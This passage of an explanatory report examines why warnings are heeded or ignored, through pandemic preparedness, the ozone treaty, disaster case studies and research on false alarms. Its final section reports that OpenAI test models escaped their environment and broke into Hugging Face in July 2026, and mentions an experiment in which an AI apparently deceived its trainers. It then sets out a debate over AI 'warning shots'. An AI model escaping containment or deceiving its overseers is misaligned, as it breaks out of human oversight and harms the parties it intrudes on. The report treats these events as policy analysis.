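Earmarked money, which a government can spend only on a stated purpose, lengthens the half-life by reducing how often a program's budget comes up for renewal. A program with a 79% chance of renewal each time has a half-life of about three years if its budget is renewed every year, and about 15 years if it is renewed every five. Congress already does this for some diseases. According to KFF, a health research group, American HIV money for poorer countries is available for five years and most other global health money for two. Money for the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccines against future epidemics, is available for only one year. The 2026 law also requires the administration to spend at least the listed amounts.

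Standing bodies help because they employ people who remember the last crisis and have a reason to argue for preparing for the next. Even a small permanent core makes a large difference. If 30% of preparedness never decays and the rest halves every three years, 34% remains after 12 years, compared with 6% if all of it decays at that rate. A body with many backers, such as the Pandemic Fund, is safer still because no single government can close it.

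Laws make neglect harder to hide, but they do not guarantee compliance. Congress could require a White House office, but it could not make the president staff it. A fixed review date gives critics another chance to notice neglect. The UN declaration on pandemics drafted for September 2026 would set the next review after three years instead of five, according to Health Policy Watch's *Political Declaration on Pandemics is Modified Ahead of UN Meeting*.

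All these measures can also protect programs that do not work or that prepare for the previous threat. Money spent on laboratories and trained staff, which are useful against many diseases, is less likely to be wasted than money spent on a stockpile for a single disease.

### Forgetting, other priorities or backlash?

Preparedness can decline because people forget the crisis, because they want to spend the money on other things, or because they remember the crisis and resent how governments responded. Forgetting should lead to gradual neglect, while competition for money should also reduce funding for programs unrelated to pandemics. Resentment should do the most damage to the institutions and methods that people associate with the response.

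The sharpest American cuts to pandemic work look more like backlash than forgetting. They fell on mRNA vaccines, the CDC and the infectious disease institute that Anthony Fauci led during COVID-19. The administration's explanations also suggest backlash. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the health agencies were applying lessons from "the damaging Biden approach of prolonged lockdowns and vaccine mandates." The American notice of withdrawal from the WHO cited the organization's "mishandling of the COVID-19 pandemic," as quoted in PracticeLink's *Cuts in global health care spending*. But officials also gave other reasons. The director of the National Institutes of Health said the infectious disease institute would focus on diseases when they emerge, the Miami Herald reported.

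Backlash explains the cuts in foreign aid less well. KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* reports that the administration canceled 86% of all US Agency for International Development awards, across every subject, which looks like general hostility to foreign aid. CEPI's contract was on the list of terminated awards, although the United States later pledged it $50 million for Ebola research. Other rich countries were also cutting aid. France reduced its contribution to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, by 58% and blamed its deficit (Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge*). Competition from other priorities probably explains more of the international decline than anger about lockdowns does.

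Fading memory is the hardest of the three to detect, because its sign is mostly that nobody defends preparedness programs. Congress's 12% cut is about what one would expect from fading memory, and would halve the budget in five and a half years if repeated annually. But a tight budget would produce the same figure. Forgetting may also have made the larger cuts easier, since few voters punish a president for removing the staff of an office they have never heard of.

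Reminding people of the crisis may help if they have forgotten it, but it could make things worse if they remember it with resentment over measures such as school closures. Some of that resentment is reasonable, since long closures set many children back. The 1976 vaccination program, for a pandemic that never came, damaged trust, and trust also suffered during COVID-19, when the pandemic was real. Governments could win back some support by first funding things that make lockdowns less likely, such as early detection and better masks, and by stating in advance what would justify restrictions and what would end them.

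## The ozone layer: a warning that was acted on

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. This layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1987, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production. Every country has since joined it, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The agreement has lasted for almost 40 years, unlike many of the promises that followed COVID-19.

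CFCs were useful because they react with almost nothing, but this also means that nothing near the ground breaks them down. Molina and Rowland calculated that they would last 40 to 150 years and drift up to heights of 20 to 40 kilometers, where ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom (Cl). The atom attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can destroy one ozone molecule after another.

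Waiting for visible damage was risky because CFCs last so long. If they last 100 years on average, 90% of those in the air will remain ten years after emissions stop, and 61% after fifty.

### Spray cans

In November 1974, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) asked a federal safety agency to ban CFC spray cans immediately. A Harvard study had predicted that the ozone layer would shrink by 10% within 15 years (ELR, *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges*, 1975). The agency refused in July 1975, citing a lack of evidence (*Additional Dates of Interest*, an online timeline).

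DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, asked for two or three years to settle the science. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of the company's role, reports DuPont's estimate that industries involving CFCs added $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed 200,000 people. DuPont also promised in a newspaper advertisement to stop making the chemicals if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health. But *Du Pont*, a critical paper by Greenpeace, quotes the company's chairman calling the theory of ozone depletion "a load of rubbish."

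Consumers and the companies that sold to them moved faster than the government. In June 1975, Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. According to the company, now called SC Johnson, an industry executive had urged it to wait for a longer study. Other large companies followed. CFC emissions from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). The federal ban then eliminated most of the rest.

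Nobody had measured any loss of ozone when the ban began. But manufacturers could easily switch to other gases or to hand pumps, so under the threshold rule even a small chance of serious harm justified the cost of the ban. Refrigerator makers had no such easy alternative, and the government put off a decision on refrigerators.

### The stalled years

In 1980, the EPA proposed extending the limits to other uses and eventually banning the chemicals. DuPont helped set up a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist this, but the group hardly needed to lobby. The public had lost interest after the aerosol ban, and the new Reagan administration had little sympathy for more regulation. The National Academy of Sciences, which had predicted an ozone loss of 16%, lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped funding its research into substitutes.

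Some of this caution was defensible, since the best estimate of the harm had fallen. But use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and solvents kept growing. By 1985, Americans were using more CFCs than before the 1974 warning, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993). European companies had never stopped selling them for aerosols.

NRDC helped keep this from becoming another case of people acting on a warning and then stopping. It sued the EPA, which had formally found in 1980 that CFCs were dangerous and then done nothing. In a settlement, the agency agreed to decide on domestic limits by 1986 (NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*).

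### A hole that nobody had predicted

In 1985, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Other scientists had expected a decline over decades, and they disagreed about whether chlorine or natural causes were to blame. The image of a "hole" in the sky alarmed the public before scientists had settled the cause.

In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to model what would happen if CFC production kept growing. Nearly every scenario led to significant ozone loss. That September, DuPont endorsed a worldwide limit on emissions. In its statement, DuPont still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, and said substitutes could be available in volume in about five years if somebody provided the incentives.

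On September 16, 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to freeze production of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and halve it by 1998. On the same day, a research plane flew into the ozone hole and found about 500 times the normal concentration of chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, just where ozone dropped sharply (C&EN (1988)). The negotiators agreed before they could see some of the best evidence about the cause.

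The first version of the treaty was too weak because it required only a 50% cut. EPA officials had said that only an 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up in the air. If so, natural processes were removing just 15% of what people emitted each year, and after a 50% cut the amount in the air would still have grown every year by 35% of the old emissions.

In February 1988, three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on March 4, writing that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions." Eleven days later, the Ozone Trends Panel, a scientific review, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere. On March 24, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. In September, Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, called for a complete phase-out, according to the Los Angeles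 Times' *The Nation* (1988).

| When | What people did | What scientists had measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–78 | Companies abandoned CFC sprays, and the US banned most of them. | CFCs in the air, but no loss of ozone |
| 1980–84 | The US shelved wider limits, and DuPont shelved substitutes. | Still no loss of ozone |
| September 1986 | DuPont backed a worldwide limit. | The Antarctic hole, with its cause in dispute |
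| September 1987 | Governments agreed to halve production. | The hole, with strong evidence of its cause just arriving |
| March 1988 | DuPont decided to stop production. | Chlorine's role in the hole, and losses over the northern hemisphere |
| 1990–92 | Governments agreed to end production by 2000, then by 1996. | Further northern losses, including in spring and summer |

The aerosol ban was a precaution taken before any harm was visible. The Montreal Protocol came after the ozone hole was discovered, although people often describe it as the same kind of precaution. Even then, doctors could not have identified anyone whose cancer the hole had caused.

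### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment every four years. In the 2022 edition, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and about 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

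The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to recovery, because it depends partly on the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, which NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributed to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. NOAA scientists still expect recovery later this century. They and their NASA colleagues estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had been as abundant as in 2000.

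The effort to protect the ozone layer has weak points. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because governments assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that the assumption has not held. The network of instruments that tracks the recovery is also shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

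### Science or profit?

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gave much of the credit to scientists and diplomats in his 1991 book *Ozone Diplomacy*. In his view, governments showed that they could act together while the science was still uncertain. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), put more weight on official assessments, which established what scientists agreed on and later how far industry could cut ozone-depleting chemicals.

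Maxwell and Briscoe give a less flattering explanation. CFCs had become a poor business for DuPont, which had been unable to raise their price in real terms for more than a decade. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors could make them. At five times the price, a company that kept only 40% of its sales volume would double its revenue, though its costs would also rise. But customers would not pay that much while they could still buy CFCs, so the new market depended on a law restricting them.

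DuPont also had a reason to want that law to apply everywhere. US producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American aerosol ban, and they might have lost more under a second domestic ban. The treaty was also likely to make them money in the short run, because limits on supply would raise the price of CFCs. The EPA projected that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

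Neither explanation alone fits the dates of DuPont's decisions. If the prospect of selling substitutes had been enough, DuPont would have asked for regulation in 1980, when it published a list of promising substitutes. Instead, it organized against regulation and stopped researching them. By 1986, the ozone hole had made strict American rules look inevitable, and DuPont preferred an international limit.

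Commercial motives alone do not easily explain the reversal in March 1988, because the economics of substitutes cannot have changed much in 20 days. The evidence had changed, and one DuPont official told Congress that nobody had mentioned the financial effects during the week of the decision. But the company had not simply followed the science, since researchers had linked chlorine to the hole the previous autumn and Heckert had still refused. Maxwell and Briscoe add that DuPont knew the panel's report would bring faster regulation, and that a vice president wanted to announce a phase-out before any rival could take the credit.

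DuPont's behavior suggests that both pressure and profit were necessary for it to support limits. In the 1970s, it faced public alarm but had no replacement ready to sell, and it fought limits. In the early 1980s, it had possible replacements but faced little pressure, and it put them aside. It supported limits only from 1986, when it had both pressure and a prospect of profit. The science mattered largely because it made regulation likely, and the substitutes gave DuPont a reason not to resist. This is one company's history, which Maxwell and Briscoe reconstructed partly with the help of DuPont officials, so it cannot show how much each cause contributed.

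DuPont's plan did not fully succeed. Electronics manufacturers, who bought the most profitable of its remaining CFCs, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards altogether. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

### Luck and design

Several of the conditions that helped were a matter of luck. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFC production, so governments did not have to persuade thousands of firms. CFCs made up a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, so even a much more expensive substitute would barely affect its price. People already feared this kind of harm for themselves and their children. The first dramatic damage appeared over Antarctica, where it could frighten the world without hurting many people.

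It was also lucky that usable substitutes were chemically possible, although DuPont looked for them in the 1970s only because CFCs were under attack. Measurement, too, depended on both luck and deliberate effort. The British scientist James Lovelock had invented an instrument that could detect tiny traces of CFCs in the air, which gave Molina and Rowland something to explain. But the chemical industry had to build a system for reporting its production, and without those figures nobody could have enforced a limit.

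The treaty's members agreed to stop importing CFCs from countries that did not join. This reduced the competitive pressure that Citigroup's chief executive described, because a country could no longer stay out and take over the business that members gave up. Suppose a country exports $100 million of CFCs a year and joining would cost it $40 million. Staying out would cost it $30 million in lost sales if members buy 30% of its exports, but about $67 million if they buy two-thirds, which makes joining cheaper. The treaty could not take effect until countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the penalty for staying out was substantial from the start.

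Poorer countries objected with good reason, since rich countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs and had caused most of the problem. The treaty gave poorer countries more time, and in 1990 rich countries agreed to set up a fund to help them pay for the switch away from CFCs. But rich countries refused to make their companies license the new technology, a decision that protected DuPont and its rivals.

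Finally, the negotiators required regular reviews of the science and allowed members to tighten the limits without writing a new treaty. In 1987, DuPont opposed an immediate reduction and European producers wanted to be able to expand, so negotiators could not get a complete ban. By 1992, governments had agreed to a complete ban that would take effect in 1996.

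## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The ozone warning led to action that has lasted, and most of the other warnings did not. Challenger and October 7 had clearer warnings than Columbia and September 11, so each stands for its pair here:

| Case | Who warned | Years from first clear warning to harm | Step that failed | Main cause | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
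| Swine flu, 1976 | The CDC's director | No pandemic came | None (false alarm) | No agreed rule for stopping | The CDC lost trust, but the US gained a national disease surveillance system |
| Kerr County flood, 2025 | Local officials | 9 | Given priority | Visible cost, invisible benefit | A state fund for sirens |
| Madoff, 2008 | Harry Markopolos | 8 | Believed | Cassandra problem | Larger rewards for informants |
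| Grenfell Tower, 2017 | Fire testers working for the government | 15 | Acted on | Diffuse responsibility | A regulator for tall buildings |
| Citigroup, 2007 | Richard Bowen | 1½ | Given priority | Competitive pressure | A new chief executive and a bailout |
| Challenger, 1986 | Engineers at NASA and Thiokol | 8 | Believed | Normalization of deviance | A redesigned joint |
| October 7, 2023 | An intelligence analyst and border observers | ¼ | Believed | Failure of imagination | Army inquiries, but no independent state inquiry |
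| Pandemic preparedness since 2020 | The WHO and other health bodies | No new pandemic yet | Kept up | Decay of preparedness | A fund for poorer countries, while American capacity shrank |
| Ozone layer | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland | 11, to the discovery of the hole | None, after a stall | (heeded) | A treaty that ended most CFC production |

Choosing the date of the first warning takes some judgment. Grenfell's 15 years become 26 if the count starts with the first cladding fire, and Challenger's eight years become six months if it starts with Roger Boisjoly's letter.

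In the six failures where the harm has already happened, the median time between warning and harm was eight years, so people usually had time to act. The shortest interval was before the October 7 attack, whose date the enemy chose. A long interval can make a warning easier to put off, because no particular day is urgent. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, about a century before Britain banned it completely.

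Someone sent a warning in every case, but that is partly because an inquiry can't find a warning that was never sent. Several warnings reached subordinates but did not get to the decision-maker in time. The chief of staff of Israel's army and the manager of the shuttle program each learned of the crucial warning only after the disaster.

Being an insider did not help much either. Markopolos was the only complete outsider among the people whose warnings failed. The others worked for the organization they were warning or under contract to it.

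### Three kinds of cause

Naming one main cause for each failure is convenient but slightly misleading. In *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise*, Bazerman describes people arguing over whether promiscuity or a lack of birth control causes teenage pregnancy, when the obvious answer is both. He and Michael Watkins call an event a "predictable surprise" if it catches an organization off guard although its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it. They blame a mixture of cognitive, organizational and political causes, and argue that a reform aimed at only one of the three will leave crucial barriers in place.

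The cognitive causes include undue optimism, self-serving ideas about who is responsible, and giving too little weight to the future. People also hesitate to pay for protection against a harm they have never experienced, and they would rather allow harm than cause it. In one experiment that Bazerman describes, participants had to decide whether to vaccinate children against a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000. The vaccine itself would kill fewer, but many participants would not accept any deaths from it.

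Most of the failures fit one heading better than the others. Disbelief about Madoff and Hamas was largely cognitive, Grenfell and Challenger were largely organizational, and Kerr County and pandemic preparedness were largely political. Citigroup is harder to place, because much of the pressure came from rival banks. But every failure had causes of all three kinds, so it is hard to imagine a disaster that would disprove the theory. The theory is more useful as a checklist for reformers than as an explanation.

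Explanations based on cognitive bias also predict more inaction than the cases show. In 1976, officials chose to vaccinate a whole country against a pandemic that most of their advisers thought unlikely. Vivid memories of 1918 can explain that choice, but then the theory needs a way to predict which bias will have the stronger effect. Consumers gave up CFC sprays even though the harm was distant and invisible, which the theory says should have made them slow to act. They could easily buy something else, and the list of biases doesn't include how easy it is to act.

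Bazerman counts September 11 as a predictable surprise. He concedes that nobody knew terrorists would use four planes to attack New York and Washington, but argues that the government knew airport security was dangerously weak. The government as a whole did know this, but his definition requires that its leaders were aware of it, which is less clear. Hindsight also makes scattered facts look more like knowledge than they were. Kerr County fits the definition better, since local officials called a flood "likely" nine months before it came.

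According to West in *Best In Brief*, Watkins and Bazerman recommend a process of recognition, prioritization and mobilization. These cover most of the steps from warning to action, but they leave out sustaining the action, which is where pandemic preparedness failed.

### Disasters that incubate

The British sociologist Barry Turner used 84 British accident inquiries to study the years before disasters. He concluded that disasters develop over a long incubation period in which people miss or misread the signs of danger (described in Choo, 2008, *Organizational disasters*). Some people start from false assumptions or cannot handle complicated information. Others do not notice when a safety rule is broken because the rule is ambiguous, or are reluctant to fear the worst.

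In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared three disasters and found that rigid beliefs, neglect of outsiders' complaints and "decoy phenomena" contributed to them. A decoy is a problem that distracts people from a more dangerous one. The idea helps explain several cases in this report. After the 1991 cladding fire, investigators blamed missing fire barriers and overlooked the panels. SEC examiners looked for front-running while Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, and Israeli forces prepared for tunnels and rockets. In each of these cases, people were working on a real or plausible problem, so they could feel they were already dealing with the danger.

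Turner's theory is weaker where people understood the danger, as Kerr County's commissioners did. Choo covers some of these cases with a category he calls risk denial, in which managers notice a warning but discount it. For example, a trial published in 2000 showed that patients taking Merck's painkiller Vioxx were four times as likely to have a heart attack or stroke as those taking a rival drug, naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. It withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after more than 80 million patients had taken the drug.

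Turner's evidence is also limited, because every inquiry he studied followed an accident. Organizations that never had a disaster may also have had rigid beliefs, decoys and ignored complaints.

### Warnings too quiet to hear

Meyer's work on warnings of war partly avoids this problem by comparing how persuasive different warnings were. In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto examined how three governments and three international organizations handled warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Their concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), argues that earlier researchers counted too many documents as warnings. Most of the reports were not clearly presented as warnings, or the warning was heavily hedged or buried in routine news.

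They found that six things mattered most:

- how hard the particular conflict was to diagnose
- how much the government had at stake in the country
- the ability and credibility of the officials who warned
- whether a few highly credible outsiders joined in
- how many other problems competed for attention
- which policies leaders already favored

Meyer said in King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) that the study challenges accounts blaming leaders for lacking the will to act.

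The Grenfell case supports his view, because the testers reported alarming results to the ministry in mild terms. The Israeli analyst also stopped short of predicting a war. But Markopolos and the engineers who wrote about the shuttle's seals could hardly have been plainer, so clearer writing would have helped in some cases and made no difference in others. Studies of foreign wars may also exaggerate the problem of vagueness, since it is easier to say exactly what is wrong with a rubber seal than what a foreign leader will do.

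### Can anyone design these failures away?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that reorganizing intelligence agencies cannot prevent strategic failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgment is divided and reforms weaken over time. Leaders often dismiss correct estimates. In his view, the usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate, are impractical or create new problems as they solve old ones.

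He repeats a story about an official who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worriers came to him predicting war, and he always denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right in about 46 years out of 48, or 96% of the time, but that accuracy was worthless because his two mistakes were about the world wars.

Betts's point about reforms has held up well. NASA's safety office, Israel's devil's advocate unit and the White House pandemic office each began as a response to a disaster, and each later stopped raising concerns or shrank.

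Betts's broader pessimism applies best to adversaries who hide their plans and adapt to defenses, as al-Qaeda, Hamas and Madoff did. It applies less well to physical hazards such as rivers, rubber seals and plastic panels. Even Madoff's fraud would have been easy to check, and the British ministry could simply have changed its guidance. Betts is probably right that some failures are inevitable, but that does not mean that any particular failure was.

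### How the causes combine

Officials have less to lose by disbelieving a warning when they share responsibility with others. Suppose that checking a warning would take an official a week, and that he would consider taking the full blame for a disaster as bad as losing 200 weeks' work. Under the threshold rule, he should check any warning with more than a 0.5% chance of being right (1 ÷ 200). If five bodies would share the blame equally, his share is equivalent to only 40 weeks' work, so he should check only warnings with more than a 2.5% chance of being right (1 ÷ 40).

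Competition rewards people for getting used to danger. As Choo recounts, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how working habits drift toward the least effort while managers push them toward the lowest cost, and how the two together can carry work past the limit of safety. Rivalry between firms adds to the pressure to cut costs. A bank that treats missing documents as a technicality buys more loans and promotes the managers who bought them. After some years, people who see nothing wrong with missing documents run much of the industry, even if nobody has changed their mind.

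As an institution decays, it loses the experts who would have listened to later warnings and been able to judge them. Markopolos needed the help of a former trader on the SEC's staff to get his first meeting there, and Israel had few specialists left who studied Hamas's ground forces.

These links are a reason to take Bazerman's advice about single remedies seriously. Suppose a warning must pass six steps, with a 90% chance of passing each of four and a 50% chance of passing each of the other two. It then leads to lasting action 16% of the time. Raising one of the weak steps to 90% brings the figure to 30%, so a reform can work as intended while most warnings still fail. Raising both brings it to 53%.

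### Remedies that make something else worse

Putting one body in charge is the natural remedy for diffuse responsibility, but it can leave a warner with nowhere else to go. If the SEC had had only its New York office, nobody inside the agency would have pressed Markopolos's case. *Enemies of Intelligence*, a CIA review of a later book by Betts, describes a similar problem. In 2005, an American commission recommended more centers to bring intelligence analysts together, but Betts pointed out that such centers reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers to sharing information.

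Adding more inspectors guards against one team getting used to a danger, but it also gives each team another reason to assume that somebody else has checked.

Making it easier to raise warnings helps people like Markopolos but also produces more false alarms. Research on tornado and hurricane warnings suggests that false alarms usually do limited damage to trust, but the damage may be greater when the same few people judge each other repeatedly. In May 1973, Israel's commanders considered an attack more likely than they did that October. A note in *Analysis, War, and Decision* reports that David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility when no attack came in May. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively with intelligence officers, and he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. The note's source is a personal communication from another scholar, so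 the evidence is weak, but the mechanism is plausible.

Long-term budgets slow the decay of preparedness, but they can also lock in preparations for the last disaster, which makes a failure of imagination more likely. Rules that bind every firm relieve competitive pressure, though if the regulator is wrong, every firm makes the same mistake.

Setting a rule in advance for what evidence will start or stop an action seems to have fewer side effects. Such a rule would have helped the swine flu advisers, the shuttle's managers and the officers who had Hamas's plan. But people can write one only for a danger they have already imagined, and somebody has to enforce it when it becomes inconvenient.

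### Are warnings usually wrong?

Critics of precaution argue that officials are right to ignore alarms because most turn out to be false. Hansen and Tickner tried to test this in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review published by the European Environment Agency. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called regulatory overreactions. They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts, but most of the cases came from four critical books and other works.

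They upheld a case only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence," meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk was not real. Four of the 88 passed:

- The swine flu program of 1976.
- American labels warning that the sweetener saccharin might cause cancer. It causes bladder cancer in rats, apparently by a mechanism that does not matter in humans.
- A 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned. It did return, but did far less damage than the year before.
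- Regulators' reluctance to allow the irradiation of food, which kills germs and appears to be safe for consumers.

Hansen and Tickner judged that 28 of the other 84 cases were real risks, including the loss of the ozone layer, and that 32 were still unresolved. Regulators had never acted in 11 cases, seven cases posed some other danger, and in six, reducing one risk would have increased another. Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

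The review supports a narrower conclusion because it leaves out alarms that regulators rightly ignored, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That claim was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it led some British parents to refuse the vaccine. The result also depends heavily on the unresolved cases. The share of false alarms among the 64 cases that were real, false or unresolved would be 6% if every unresolved risk turned out to be real, and 56% if none did.

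*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticizes the original version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox argues that it labeled highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and that such criteria could hide false alarms even if many existed. The list partly supports this, since it puts the flavor enhancer monosodium glutamate in the same category as the ozone layer. Hansen and Tickner admit that the sorting is partly subjective, but say they made their reasoning transparent so that others could repeat it. They remain confident that genuine false alarms are few.

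A regulator who acts only when almost certain will rarely restrict something harmless but will often act late, so a low number of false alarms would not prove that regulators have the balance right, either. Hansen and Tickner think that agencies do tend to wait for near-certainty. In the oak example, even the cheapest policy produced many false alarms, felling far more trees that would have stood than trees that would have fallen.

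A study by the sociologist Allan Mazur gives a better idea of how often prominent warnings are right, because it did not start from a list of suspected mistakes. Mazur took 31 public controversies over technology and health from 1948 to 1971, collected by another researcher in the 1970s, and checked decades later whether the warnings had been right. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. The valid ones came more often from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more likely to appear when other health scares were not in the news. How heavily a warning was promoted had no bearing on whether it was valid.

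Molina and Rowland's warning fits the first pattern, and so does the swine flu warning, which came from a government official and was false. But Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT, was working as a writer, not at a research institution. All 31 warnings had become national controversies, so tips to a financial regulator are surely wrong much more often than 13 times in 31. The claim that warnings are "usually wrong" seems false for health warnings that reach the front page. Even where it is true, it does not settle whether a small precaution is worth taking.

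### What was different about the ozone layer

Some of the failures shared several advantages of the ozone warning. Companies could replace CFC sprays cheaply, and delaying Challenger's launch or telephoning the organizations that recorded Madoff's trades would also have cost little. The burned seals and the wall of flame on the testers' rig were dramatic physical evidence, as the ozone hole was. The ozone negotiators also did not have an unusually long time to act.

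The response to CFCs had three other features that are harder to find in the failures. First, an outside group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, could force a decision by suing the government when it stalled, while the coroner after the Lakanal House fire could only demand a reply. Second, the largest producer of CFCs came to expect a profit from the limits, but nobody with comparable power stood to gain from stopping Madoff or grounding the shuttle. Third, governments could begin with a weak treaty and tighten it as evidence arrived. Challenger's managers had one night to decide whether to launch, although they could have begun fixing the joint years earlier.

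A single success is not enough to show which of these features mattered, or whether any did. Suppose ten irrelevant features each occur in just one of eight cases, by chance. The probability that at least one of them occurs in the only success is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or 74%. Anyone who looks through enough details of the ozone story will therefore probably find something that seems to explain it.

More examples of successful warnings would help, and some exist. PreventionWeb reports that five case studies in the European Environment Agency's second volume of *Late lessons* illustrate the benefits of responding quickly to a warning. Other successes may be impossible to find. *Analysis, War, and Decision* quotes the historian Avi Shlaim, who points out that if analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because it has lost the advantage of surprise, everyone concludes that the analysts were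 wrong, even though their warning worked.

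## The July 2026 breach by OpenAI models, and the dispute over AI warning shots

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach injured nobody. A month later, OpenAI called it a "warning shot," meaning an AI incident short of catastrophe that could alert people to a greater danger. AI researchers had been arguing for years about whether such an incident would lead anyone to act.

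### Would an incident change anything?

In 2022, pessimists cited COVID-19 as a reason not to count on governments to manage the risk from AI. The pandemic had killed millions of people, yet governments were still paying for experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The pessimists argued that this was the easier problem, because only a few researchers had a stake in that work, whereas enormous sums depend on AI, and the case that AI could cause a catastrophe is harder to follow.

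Critics replied that COVID-19 was a single case, and that governments can be good at one task and bad at another. Governments had prepared for the year 2000 computer bug, tracked asteroids and helped to secure Soviet nuclear weapons. They added that major reforms often take six to ten years, so two years was too soon to judge. The critics were partly right, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the most dangerous of these experiments. COVID-19 is also a poor test because nobody has settled whether it came from a laboratory, so it was never a clear warning about laboratories.

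Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think an incident helps only those who have prepared for it. Suppose an AI system running hospital equipment caused several thousand deaths. Hospitals might first blame power cuts or a faulty software update, and many people would have made up their minds before investigators found the real cause. For the incident to work as a warning, people must already have decided that such an event would be alarming, recognize it quickly, and know what to do next. Even experts can fail at this. The campaigners say AI safety researchers had agreed that they would want to stop if an AI deceived its trainers. When an experiment at the AI company Anthropic found something like that, the researchers argued about whether it counted.

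A related view is that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an AI system's misbehavior, and that whether they draw it depends on what they expect AI to become. Parents can laugh at a toddler's cruelty because nearly all toddlers grow into decent adults, and someone who expects AI to mature in the same way can laugh at its misbehavior too.

Others think governments could be moved to act on AI without a disaster. Governments understood how destructive nuclear weapons would be before anyone detonated one, and politicians who realize that AI could kill them too might treat it as seriously as a war. But early alarm about nuclear weapons led the United States to build one before Germany could. The United States and the Soviet Union later said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they never agreed on how to do it. A government alarmed about AI might likewise try to build the most powerful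 system first.

### What a warning shot needs

In 2026, researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of superhuman AI listed the conditions that a successful warning shot would have to meet:

- It is likely to happen at all.
- It is timely, coming while people can still prevent a catastrophe.
- It is visceral, so people notice it and remember it.
- It is sudden, so they don't get used to it gradually.
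- It is unexpected enough to make them reconsider what they believe.
- People attribute it to AI.
- It causes a backlash against AI development, not a rush to build more AI for protection.
- A suitable policy is ready, with supporters in a position to promote it.

They then applied most of these conditions to imagined disasters. A pandemic that someone created with AI's help would be visceral and sudden, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved. An attack on the power grid would be easier to trace to AI, but would probably lead to more spending on AI for defense. They concluded that an effective warning shot may never come, so governments should act now.

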